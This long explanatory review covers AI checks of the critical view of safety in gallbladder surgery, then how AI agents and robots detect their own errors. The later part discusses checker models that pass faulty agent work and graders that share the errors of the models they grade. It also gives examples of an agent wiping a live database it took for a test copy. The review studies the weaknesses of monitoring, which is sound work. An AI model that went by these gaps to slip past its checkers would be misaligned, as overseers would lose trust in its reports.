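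An AI check is attractive because surgeons who cut the wrong duct rarely doubt that it's the right one, and a program that scores only the picture is unaffected by what the surgeon believes. But the program works from the same flat picture as the surgeon and can't detect a duct hidden in scar tissue. Even a perfect program would only confirm that the surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety, and the effect of that view on injury rates is uncertain.

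### From video to a decision

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, describe a system that works in these steps:

1. It takes one frame per second from the 90 seconds before the surgeon applies the first clip.
2. For each frame, a neural network trained on expert ratings estimates the probability that each of the three conditions is met.
3. The system multiplies the three probabilities, so one doubtful condition lowers the whole score.
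4. It uses the lowest score from the last three seconds, so a single misleading frame can't trigger a confirmation.
5. If this score reaches a fixed threshold, the system confirms the critical view. Otherwise it asks the surgeon to keep verifying.

Under the stricter of two rules that Xiang and colleagues tested, the product of the three conditions' percentages has to reach about 66%. Three conditions at 87% each would just pass, but two at 95% and one at 70% would fail because their product is 63%.

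Researchers usually judge the network by its average precision. They rank the frames from most to least likely to meet a condition, then check how often the frames near the top meet it. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of frames that meet the condition. An average precision of 67% therefore doesn't mean the system is right 67% of the time.

Some systems find the anatomy first and then score the conditions. *CasCVS-Net*, by Toh, Ren and colleagues (2026), draws boxes around the structures, traces their outlines using the boxes, and scores the conditions using the outlines. Removing the link between the outlines and the scores lowered its average precision from 67% to 56%.

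The structures that matter most here are the hardest to outline. Toh and colleagues measured how much the system's outlines overlapped with the experts', where 100% is a perfect match. The overlap averaged 47% across everything in the picture, but only 15% for the cystic plate and the triangle.

### The SAGES challenge

The surgical society SAGES organised a public competition to compare these systems. For *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025), the organisers collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Raters had to pass an exam on the scoring rules, and 20 of the 106 people contacted qualified. Each video received ratings from three of the 20.

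Even these trained experts often disagreed. In Xiang and colleagues' vote counts, all three raters found the critical view complete in 128 videos and none did in 559. They split on the other 313, almost a third of the total.

Thirteen teams entered, and the best average precision was 69%, compared with 59% for existing methods. Alapatt and colleagues also report that calibration error fell by more than 80%, so the best systems' predicted probabilities matched the experts' ratings much more closely than before.

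SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) gives a more favorable figure of about 96% "concordance with expert annotations" for the winner, the company Theator. The summary doesn't define concordance, and high agreement can be easy to achieve when most operations fail the check. In one set of 431 videos that Cosma and colleagues describe, only 4.33% showed a complete critical view, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 96% of the time.

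Alapatt and colleagues also overstate the case for the check. They cite Way and colleagues for the claim that the critical view, used properly, prevents over 97% of major bile duct injuries. But Way and colleagues found that 97% of injuries arose from misperception, which doesn't show how many the critical view would prevent.

### Errors that an average can hide

The challenge scored how well systems recognise the three conditions, but did not address how a system should turn its scores into a decision. Xiang and colleagues studied that question using the same videos. They counted a video as adequate if a majority of its raters accepted each condition. They called an inadequate video "disputed" if one of the three raters had accepted all the conditions, and "clear" if none had.

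The standard method sets the threshold to allow a certain average rate of false confirmations, here 10% of inadequate videos. The stricter rule, which Xiang and colleagues call certified confirmation, also requires the rate to stay below 10% among disputed videos. It sets the same limit for several groups of countries and equipment makers, and for confirmations that come before the raters could see all three conditions.

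They set both thresholds on 700 videos and tested them on the other 300:

| | Standard rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| All inadequate videos wrongly confirmed | 25 of 238 (11%) | 7 of 238 (3%) |
| Disputed videos wrongly confirmed | 8 of 39 (21%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Clear failures wrongly confirmed | 17 of 199 (9%) | 5 of 199 (3%) |
| Adequate videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
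| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The standard rule met the 10% error limit on average, but its error rate on disputed videos was about twice that. A hospital that relied on the 10% figure would have underestimated how often the rule was wrong in these operations.

Xiang and colleagues fixed the thresholds and analysis before they downloaded the test labels, and ran the test once, so they could not have adjusted the method until it gave the desired result. But 39 disputed videos is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the standard rule's error rate runs from 9% to 37%. The result is more convincing because the 700 development videos showed the same pattern, with false confirmations in 21% of disputed videos and 6% of clear failures.

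The evidence for the stricter rule is weaker. Two errors in 39 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%, so the test doesn't prove that the rule keeps the error rate below 10%. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that new videos resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but the two sets differed. For example, 29% of the development videos were adequate, compared with 21% of the test videos.

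### Why errors gather where experts disagree

A rule that passes 10% of inadequate videos will pass those with the highest scores. These tend to look the most like adequate videos, and some experts would accept them.

Suppose that 10 of the 20 raters would accept one video, but only two would accept another. A random panel of three has a 50% chance of rejecting the first video. In 79% of those rejections, one of the three would vote to accept, making the video disputed. A panel would reject the second video 98% of the time, and 73% of those rejections would be unanimous. Software that has learned what experts look for will score the first video higher, so most of its false confirmations will be of videos like the first.

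The average also forces a trade-off between the two groups:

$$F = \pi D + (1-\pi)C$$

Here *F* is the overall rate of false confirmations, *D* is the rate among disputed videos, *C* is the rate among clear failures, and π is the share of inadequate videos that are disputed. In the development videos, π was 27%. If *F* is 10% and *C* is 6%, then *D* is 21%. If better software halves *C* to 3% and the engineers lower the threshold until *F* is back at 10%, *D* rises to 29%.

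Xiang and colleagues prove more generally that, among all rules with the same average error rate, the one that confirms the most adequate videos also wrongly confirms the most disputed ones. The proof assumes that each panel is drawn at random from a larger pool of experts. The challenge assigned raters automatically, but Alapatt and colleagues don't describe the process as random.

The experiments support only part of this theory. They give better evidence that errors cluster in disputed videos than that improving the software makes this worse. Across 11 versions of the software, the more accurate ones tended to make more errors on disputed videos, with a correlation of 0.89. But the 95% confidence interval was −0.03 to 0.92, so the trend could be due to chance. In the final test, the less accurate of two versions made more of these errors, 12 versus 8.

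Many experts would agree with some of the confirmations counted as errors. Xiang and colleagues estimate that, at the software's present accuracy, a majority of the 20 experts would reject 56% of the disputed videos that the standard rule confirms, so most of the current errors are real. With ideal software this would fall to 23%, and the disputed videos it confirmed would mostly show operations on which experts are genuinely divided. These estimates come from a statistical model because only three people rated each video.

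Even a divided vote seems a good reason not to confirm, because asking the surgeon to look again takes only a little time and a cut through the wrong duct can't be undone.

### How many disputed videos the rule needs

To guarantee a low error rate among disputed videos, engineers need enough of them to set the threshold. The minimum number *n* has to satisfy

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$$

where α is the highest acceptable rate of false confirmations and δ is the acceptable risk of approving a threshold that exceeds it. If the true rate is exactly α, the left side is the chance of seeing no false confirmations in *n* disputed videos. It has to be small, because otherwise a clean record could easily be luck.

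If the limit is 10% and δ is 0.1, the minimum is 22 videos. The chance of a clean record is 0.9²¹, or 10.9%, with 21 videos, which is slightly too high, and 9.8% with 22. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 230 videos, since 0.99²³⁰ is 9.9%.

These minimums apply only if the system makes no errors on those videos. Xiang and colleagues had 135 disputed development videos, enough to certify the 10% limit with up to eight errors, or about 6%. The gap between 6% and 10% is a safety margin, and it is one reason the stricter rule confirms so few operations.

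They consider a 10% limit lax for a check just before clipping, but a 1% limit would require far more data. It would take 230 disputed videos. Only 174 of the 1,000 SAGES videos are disputed, so finding 230 would mean collecting about 1,300 videos and having three experts rate each one. The threshold would also have to be high enough that the system confirmed none of the 230.

Many datasets can't support even the 10% limit. The development part of Endoscapes, a widely used public collection of gallbladder videos, has only 20 disputed cases. A dataset released with only the majority verdicts is no use here, because nobody can tell which cases were disputed.

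### What a confirmation is worth

The stricter rule wrongly confirmed only 3% of inadequate videos, but inadequate videos outnumbered adequate ones by almost four to one. That 3% came to seven videos, and the system confirmed eight adequate ones, so nearly half of its confirmations were wrong.

A surgeon who sees the confirmation needs to know how often it is right, which the limit on false confirmations doesn't establish. Xiang and colleagues tried instead to limit the share of confirmations that are wrong. On the development videos, they found no threshold that could guarantee even a 30% limit.

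Xiang and colleagues also tried a weaker rule that protected each group only on average. With it, the system confirmed more of the adequate videos on time (11 of 62) than under the stricter rule, and still wrongly confirmed only two disputed ones. But when they repeated the calibration on resampled development data, the weaker rule broke at least one of its limits about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the stricter rule.

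Better recognition would help too. The network in this study had an average precision of 57% on the development videos, well below the best challenge entry. With ideal software, the stricter rule might confirm about two thirds of adequate operations, but that estimate is very uncertain because each video had only three votes.

All of these error rates measure agreement with experts, not injuries to patients. No dataset of the critical view records bile duct injuries, which are so rare that even 1,000 operations would include only about three major ones. Xiang and colleagues don't claim that a disputed video shows more dangerous anatomy than any other inadequate one. In all eight disputed videos that the standard rule confirmed, most raters considered one condition unmet. In five it was the requirement that only two structures enter the gallbladder, and in three it was the requirement that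 the triangle be cleared.

### Breaking each condition into smaller questions

General-purpose vision-language models can also assess the critical view. In *Sum-of-Checks* (2026), You, Goldberg and colleagues worked with surgeons to divide each condition into smaller yes-or-no questions. The surgeons gave each question a fixed weight, and a condition's score is the total weight of the questions the model answers "yes". An uncertain answer counts as "no".

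You and colleagues tested the method on 791 frames from Endoscapes, with four labelled examples in each prompt. For each model, they compared it with the best of several simpler ways of asking:

| Model | Best simpler method | Sum-of-Checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.1% | 36.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 37.0% |

The figures are average precision. The smaller questions weren't enough on their own, because GPT-4.1 mini scored only 30.5% without the labelled examples. It also did worse, at 34.3%, when it combined the answers itself instead of using the surgeons' weights.

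The models were consistent on questions about visibility, such as whether an instrument blocked the camera, but much less consistent on questions about the anatomy, which determines whether it is safe to cut.

One example from the paper shows a risk in adding up the answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether the triangle was clear, it answered "no" to two questions about whether the surgeon had removed the fat and fibrous tissue. But its answer that liver was visible through the triangle added 0.3, and its satisfactory answers about the field of view, camera angle and instruments added 0.1 each. The total of 0.6 was above the passing mark of 0.5.

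The experts had judged the triangle clear, so the final verdict was correct and the model was wrong about the tissue. But the same answers would pass a triangle that really was full of fat. A weighted sum lets good visibility make up for missing evidence about the anatomy, whereas a surgeon has to meet every condition. A safer design would treat the most important questions as requirements.

Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores don't show what current models can do. Systems specially trained in the anatomy score much higher. Xu, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment*, reached 68% on Endoscapes, though You and colleagues used only half of the test frames. Xu, Luo and Chen's system also uses small questions, but it first maps the structures and their positions. A version without the map, the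 small questions or the specially trained model that weighs the answers had an average precision of 44%. Adding the map alone raised it to 54%.

Xu and colleagues also trained their system to explain its verdicts, and a surgeon rated the explanations for 30 samples as mostly reasonable. But the training explanations came from another model that already knew the correct answer, so the system may have learned to argue convincingly for a verdict. A convincing explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is right, and surgeons who had cut the wrong duct also gave plausible explanations.

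### Tests during live operations

Cosma and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and found 39 studies that directly developed or tested software for recognising this anatomy. Six tested the software in an operating room, and one followed its use after hospitals adopted it. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients, and no trial had randomly assigned patients to surgery with or without the software.

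In one live study, the software detected the critical view in all 40 operations, and three surgeons who independently reviewed the cases agreed with it every time. If the view was present every time, the study can't show whether the software would notice that it was missing.

In the other study, also of 40 operations, the software agreed with the surgeon in 33 of the 34 operations in which the surgeon reported the view, and in all six in which the surgeon did not. Six cases are too few to rule out a false confirmation rate as high as 39%. The study also judged the software against the surgeon's own report, which is what an independent check should question.

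Most patients in both studies had planned operations. Studies in this field often include few or no cases with severe inflammation, bleeding or scarring, the conditions in which surgeons most need help.

Software can also perform worse outside the hospitals where researchers developed it. One program selects a short video clip that should show the critical view. The clip was good enough to judge the view in 91% of cases in the original test, but only 75% at four hospitals. Another program, which marks tissue as safe or unsafe to dissect, found only 52% of the safe area in outside tests.

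High overall accuracy can hide serious faults. A program that used glowing dye to help find the common bile duct was right in 94% of 499 short clips. Only 31 clips did not show the duct, but the program wrongly reported it in 25 of them.

Researchers also ran the program that marks safe and unsafe tissue on 11 videos of operations with bile duct injuries and 11 without. Surgeons worked outside the safe area more often in the operations with injuries. But the actions that caused the injuries occurred in safe, unsafe and unmarked areas, so it is unclear whether a warning would have prevented the injuries.

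A trial to test whether the software prevents injuries would need tens of thousands of patients, as many as a trial of the critical view itself. Cosma and colleagues suggest introducing the software to hospitals in random order and using national registries to count injuries. They also want researchers to run it silently first and count its errors before any surgeon sees its advice.

### Feedback after the operation

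Feedback after surgery is less risky because the surgeon isn't about to cut anything. It also addresses experts' lack of time to review routine operations by hand, a problem that Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) raise in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*.

*Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports encouraging results from a small randomised trial. The trial enrolled 22 inexperienced surgeons from ten Chinese hospitals, and 18 finished. Each did five operations. After each operation, half the surgeons spent 30 minutes discussing a software-generated report with an experienced coach, and the others spent the same time studying alone.

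In the coached group, one of nine surgeons reached the critical view in the first operation and seven of nine did in the fifth. In the other group, the number rose from none to one. The coached surgeons also had better overall performance scores by the end, but the number of adverse events during surgery did not differ significantly between the groups.

The control group had neither the software nor a coach, so the trial can't show how much the software contributed. A coach who watched the videos without the software might have done just as well. Wu and colleagues also excluded patients with acutely inflamed gallbladders.

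*Surgical Intelligence Can Lead to Higher Adoption of Best Practices* (Fried, Ortenzi and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger group, without randomisation. Two surgical departments used Theator's software to score every gallbladder removal and set a goal of reaching the critical view in 75% of them. The rate rose from 39% in the three months before the campaign to 69% in the last three months, across 279 operations by 46 surgeons.

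The study had no comparison group, and the campaign included meetings and training as well as software. Several researchers worked for Theator or advised it. The same software gave surgeons their scores and measured the improvement. If surgeons had learned to show the camera what the software scored, their scores could have risen without a similar gain in safety.

The software's scores also reverse the pattern that human reviewers found in other studies. At the start, the software found a cleared triangle in 88% of operations but two visible structures entering the gallbladder in only 42%. In the other studies, surgeons usually showed two structures but cleared the triangle much less often. Fried and colleagues report over 95% agreement between the software and two surgeons on these videos. The departments may have been unusual, or the software and its reviewers may have applied the conditions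 differently from reviewers elsewhere.

Software may also help with record-keeping. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared software with surgeons' notes, using expert review of the videos as the standard. According to Cosma and colleagues, the software documented the critical view better than the notes did across 279 videos. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri also worked on the study by Fried and colleagues, which probably covered the same 279 operations, so the result is not independent evidence. The software was still only moderately good. Given one operation with the view and one without, it would have scored the one with the view higher 77% of the time.

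### Would surgeons rely on it too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Most evidence on how surgeons respond to this kind of software comes from recorded videos, where a mistake harms nobody.

In one such experiment, adding outlines of the anatomy to the video changed 27% of surgeons' answers. Reviewers considered 70% of the changes safer, so by their judgment about 19% of all answers became safer and another 8% changed without becoming safer. The overall effect seems good, but it depends on how often the outlines are right.

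*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system they built to highlight an "alert zone" near the main bile duct. Cosma and colleagues report that the share of correct choices about where to cut rose from 58% to 90% in a small randomised video experiment with an alert-zone system. This is a large improvement, but choosing a spot on a recorded video is easier than operating, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when the highlighted zone is wrong.

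A false confirmation does harm when it reassures a surgeon who was hesitating and would otherwise have X-rayed the ducts or called a colleague, but it makes no difference if the surgeon was going to cut anyway. Surgeons probably hesitate more over anatomy that experts disagree about, which is also where the standard rule makes the most errors. Xiang and colleagues similarly warn that an unprotected system would be most persuasive where it is least reliable.

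Under the stricter rule, however, the system would have asked surgeons to keep verifying in 285 of the 300 test operations, including 54 of the 62 with an adequate view. Surgeons who see the same message in 95% of operations will probably start to ignore it. Naming the missing condition would make the message more useful, but when Xiang and colleagues tried this, the system identified every missing condition in only 15% of disputed videos.

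Visual aids can also draw attention away from other things. In the model-head experiment, nearly all the surgeons with outlines on their screens overlooked a loose screw.

To measure automation bias properly, researchers would have to show surgeons some wrong outputs and record how often the surgeons follow them. Cosma and colleagues recommend including such outputs in future studies. They also advise against any "green light" display that seems to give permission to cut, and want the software to show nothing when the image is poor or its confidence is low.

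### Reports about an AI navigation device

Surgeons already use some AI devices in other kinds of surgery. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, covers the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device.

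By then, the device had been on sale for about three years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the cases allegedly involved the device giving surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were.

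Fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from one patient, and a surgeon allegedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not review the records or verify the claims in the lawsuits.

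Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the device or its AI and any injury. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using the device when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed the device but did not design or make it.

The rise in reports doesn't show that AI made the device more dangerous. The figures don't include the number of operations, and surgeons may have used the device much more after 2021. The FDA warns that reports can be incomplete, that several can describe the same incident, and that they can't establish a cause. To find out whether the AI contributed, investigators would need the number of operations done with each software version and recordings of both the instrument's position on the screen and its true position.

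According to the investigation, most medical devices with AI don't have to be tested on patients before they are sold in the United States. Manufacturers can instead cite similar devices that the FDA has already authorised, even if those contain no AI.

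## How can an agent discover that its picture of the world is wrong?

An agent can compare the result of an action with what it predicted, read back the state it has just changed, test whether its input resembles its training data, or consult a second source. In recent experiments, each method catches some errors, but they all work much better on actions that fail than on actions that go smoothly but affect the wrong target, as in surgical misidentification.

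Take the office agent that empties the live customer database, thinking it is the test copy:

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Compare prediction with result | The agent predicts an empty database and gets one, so there is no alarm |
| Read the state back | The database is empty, as the task required, unless the agent also reads the server's name |
| Look for unfamiliar input | Both databases have the same layout, so nothing looks unusual |
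| Consult a second source | A list of servers exposes the mistake, but a second model looking at the same tables probably doesn't |

### Comparing the prediction with the result

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure detector for surgical robots. A neural network, trained only on successful demonstrations, uses the last four camera images and the next four movement commands to estimate what the camera should show after the robot carries out the commands. The detector then scores how much the real image differs from that estimate and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

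To set the threshold, the researchers let the robot complete the task *N* times and record the highest score from each run. They sort these scores and take the one at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful run. With 19 runs and α at 5%, this is the 19th score, the highest of all. With fewer than 19 runs, no threshold can guarantee 5%. The guarantee also assumes that new successful runs resemble the earlier ones.

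The researchers tested the detector on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot, with 90 natural failures and 230 that they caused on purpose. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the main version caught 95.6% of failures with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Over four training runs, it caught an average of 93.4% with a false alarm rate of 4.7%, which is a better guide to what another team could expect. At those average rates, if the robot failed one attempt in 20, about half of the alarms would be false.

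The detector processes eight time steps at a time, which span less than a second on the real robot, so a slow drift could look normal in every window. When it did catch a failure, the alarm came about a second after the failure began. That may be soon enough to recover a slipping needle, but not to prevent a cut.

A robot that neatly clips the wrong duct would probably still pass a test that compares the network's prediction with the camera image, because the two would match. The surgeons on Way and colleagues' tapes had the same problem, because the common bile duct moved as they expected the cystic duct to move. A prediction can reveal a misidentification only if the two possibilities would lead to different results. Following the duct downwards is a better test, because the two ducts end in different places.

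### Reading back what the action changed

When a command works but the reply gets lost, an agent may repeat the command and, for example, send a payment twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy in a simulator. After an unclear reply, a program around the agent's tools looks up the state of the system and repeats the action only if the first attempt had no effect. The lookup can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", because some systems take a while to show a change.

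In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest level of simulated faults, an agent that retried without checking first duplicated an action in 72% of 25 runs, compared with 20% for an agent that checked before retrying. In a second task, recording an invoice, the rates were 76% and 20%.

Checking seems to have helped more than retrying. In a separate comparison, an agent that only checked completed about 80% of its tasks, one that only retried completed 58%, and one that did both completed 72%. The gap between 80% and 72% may be due to chance.

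The experiment also shows that a check can easily leave something out. On the customer task, the agent with the lookup had a 100% success rate at every fault level, although it duplicated actions in up to 20% of runs. The written success condition covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages, so a run that sent two could still pass. Mansoor and colleagues warn of a similar gap in the invoice task, where a check that the invoice exists would pass one with the wrong amount. A lookup can also return old information if the system hasn't finished updating.

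Whether an agent discovers an error also depends on where it looks. *VeriCUA* (2026) separates the record of what an agent saw and did, the current screen, and the saved state of the computer. These three can disagree. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateAct* that a spreadsheet shows the same total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number. An agent that needs to know which it is has to open the file.

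One agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 works mainly on files and application data instead of screenshots. When the agent declares a task finished, a separate checker inspects the saved result. The checker gets the original instructions and access to the computer, but not the agent's plan or its account of the work. In one task, the agent had to import 14 calendar events. The downloads folder contained a complete copy, but the checker found only eight events in the calendar.

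The checker did much worse when the agent had saved the wrong content in the right place. Of 108 tasks, 105 reached the checker, and the agent had done 29 of those perfectly:

| | Perfect results | Faulty results |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passed | 28 | 68 |
| Checker rejected | 1 | 8 |

Of the 105 results that reached the checker, 29 (28%) were perfect, as were 28 of the 96 that passed (29%). The final verdict therefore gave the user almost no help in judging whether a result was perfect. These figures understate the checker's value, because earlier rejections had already sent the agent back to work on 28 tasks, six of which ended perfectly. Without the checker, the success rate fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of only four tasks.

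Yang and colleagues judge that better checks of this kind could have caught only 14 of the 68. In most of the others, the agent had reasoned badly or misread the instructions, and a checker that read the same documents in the same way arrived at the same wrong value. Hiding the agent's account from the checker prevented that account from swaying it, but the checker still shared the agent's sources and presumably its model, since all the runs used Claude Opus 4.8.

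### Noticing unfamiliar input

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and produces movements for a robot. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, developed two ways to detect when such a robot is failing. The first measures how unusual the model's internal activity is:

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

*f* is the list of numbers that the network computes just before it produces a movement, μ is the average of those lists over the training data, and Σ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If the list had only one number, *d*² would be its squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, so a value three standard deviations away would score 9.

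The second method compares successive plans. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the new plan overlaps with the rest of the old one. If the two plans keep differing where they overlap, the robot is probably failing at its task.

Seligmann and colleagues tested both methods on real tasks with two robot models, π0.5 and X-VLA. A score of 1 means that the detector ranks every failed run above every successful one:

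| Task and model | Unfamiliar input | Inconsistent plans | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Combining the two methods by raising an alarm whenever either one does can be worse than using the better one alone, because it adds the other's false alarms. But nobody knows in advance which kind of failure a new task will produce, and the combination was more dependable across tasks.

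A robot can also fail by standing still or drifting off course while its plans stay consistent and its view looks familiar. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with a separate detector for such failures. The detector uses a vision-language model to answer questions about a video of the robot and determine whether the task is progressing. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) aims to tell failing runs from successful ones early and with less computation, using the robot model's internal activity.

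Seligmann and colleagues note that unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure and that some failures show no visual anomaly. A misidentified duct often looks normal, so a detector trained on ordinary operations might miss the error. It would be more likely to flag rare anatomy or heavy bleeding, even when the surgeon had identified the duct correctly.

### When two checks share their mistakes

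A second source is most useful when it gets its information in a different way from the first, because it is then less likely to miss the same errors. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, finally stopped because of a spinning wheel, not anything its cameras showed.

Suppose each of two checks misses a share *m* of all errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss *m*² of the errors. Correlation is the excess over *m*² divided by its largest possible value, *m*(1 − *m*), so

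$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each check misses 10% of errors (*m*), two independent checks together miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, they together miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, because the second check misses 55% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 10%. A single check that missed 5% would be better than this pair.

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

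Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the agreement among accurate models, since they would all give the right answer and all be marked wrong. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that adding a second strong model would make a strong model safe.

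The overlap in errors also affects models that grade other models. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, sometimes more so when the models came from the same company. They underrated more accurate models by marking their correct answers as mistakes.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, whose questions may have been more or less surprising. The 0.77 figure also can't be used directly in the formula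 above, because it describes the size of forecast errors, not whether a check missed something.

A vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The paper seems too generous in taking this as a sign that the group knows nearly every answer, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

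The best single model is easier to pick after the results are known. A user who doesn't know which model is best might still do better with a vote among the models than with one chosen at random. But for an agent about to delete something, agreement among models is much weaker evidence than the server's name.

### Asking the same model to look again

A model that checks its own answer has the same training and usually the same evidence as before. Its first answer is also now part of its input, and a language model tends to continue a text in a way that fits what is already there. This is a likely reason models often repeat their first mistake when they check their answers.

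Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated two reasons for such failures: the model may be unable to recognise the error, or it may be able to and not do so. He inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the beginning of the model's own reply. He then measured the "blind spot":

$$1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

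A model that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its correction rate. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Some of the questions were as simple as adding one and one, so the models were clearly able to answer them.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gave the model no new information and didn't tell it that anything was wrong. Tsui traces the effect to training examples. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no "wait", "but" or similar word that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by models that reason step by step, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

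The 14 models were not reasoning models, so the 64.5% probably overstates the problem in today's leading systems. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The inserted errors were often easy for a model to recognise, whereas a model's natural errors tend to seem correct to it. A word like "Wait" can prompt a model to use information it already has, but it can't supply a missing server name or reveal a duct behind scar tissue.

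The same limit applied when Vo and colleagues let a model zoom in on altered pictures and its accuracy hardly improved. Looking again helps more when the model gets a different kind of evidence, such as the saved file instead of the screenshot.

### Confirming the answer or trying to refute it

An instruction such as "confirm that this is right" encourages the agent to collect evidence that fits. The office agent could report that the database has the expected tables and columns, and customer names in the right format. Both databases have these features, so they don't show which one is open.

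An agent can test an identification by asking what it would see if the identification were wrong, and then looking for it. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it is connected to a test copy of a database rather than the live one. The live database would probably contain orders from the past hour. If recent orders would appear in 95% of checks on the live database but only 2% of checks on the test copy, finding them would cut the agent's confidence to 16%, and finding none would raise it to 99.4%. Checking the layout, however carefully, would leave its confidence at 90%, because both databases have the same layout.

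Dekker and Hugh recommend this kind of search to surgeons. Nobody seems to have tested the two instructions against each other on AI models, but Tsui's experiment shows that who appears to have made a claim can change whether a model corrects it, so the framing of a check plausibly matters. You and colleagues found that asking models small questions about surgical images helped a little, but those questions were about signs of a good view, not signs that the surgeon has the wrong duct.

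In one *StateAct* case, an agent had to fill in the status of 40 sales contacts. A checker worked out all 40 again from the original material and rejected one because it came from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email that replaced the record, and the corrected result passed. Checking the answer only against the record the agent had used would have confirmed the mistake.

A fair test would give a model a mixture of correct and incorrect identifications, change only the instruction, and count how often it accepts a wrong one and how often it rejects a correct one. The second count matters because a model told to find problems may invent them, and one that objects to everything would catch every error but be useless. Even a well-chosen question fails if the model can't see the answer or reports seeing something that isn't there.

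### What the gallbladder robot checked

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot from Johns Hopkins University and its partners that clipped and cut the tubes of pig gallbladders outside the body. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders, none of which had been used in its training. No person intervened in the surgical steps, but people loaded the clips and swapped the tools, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

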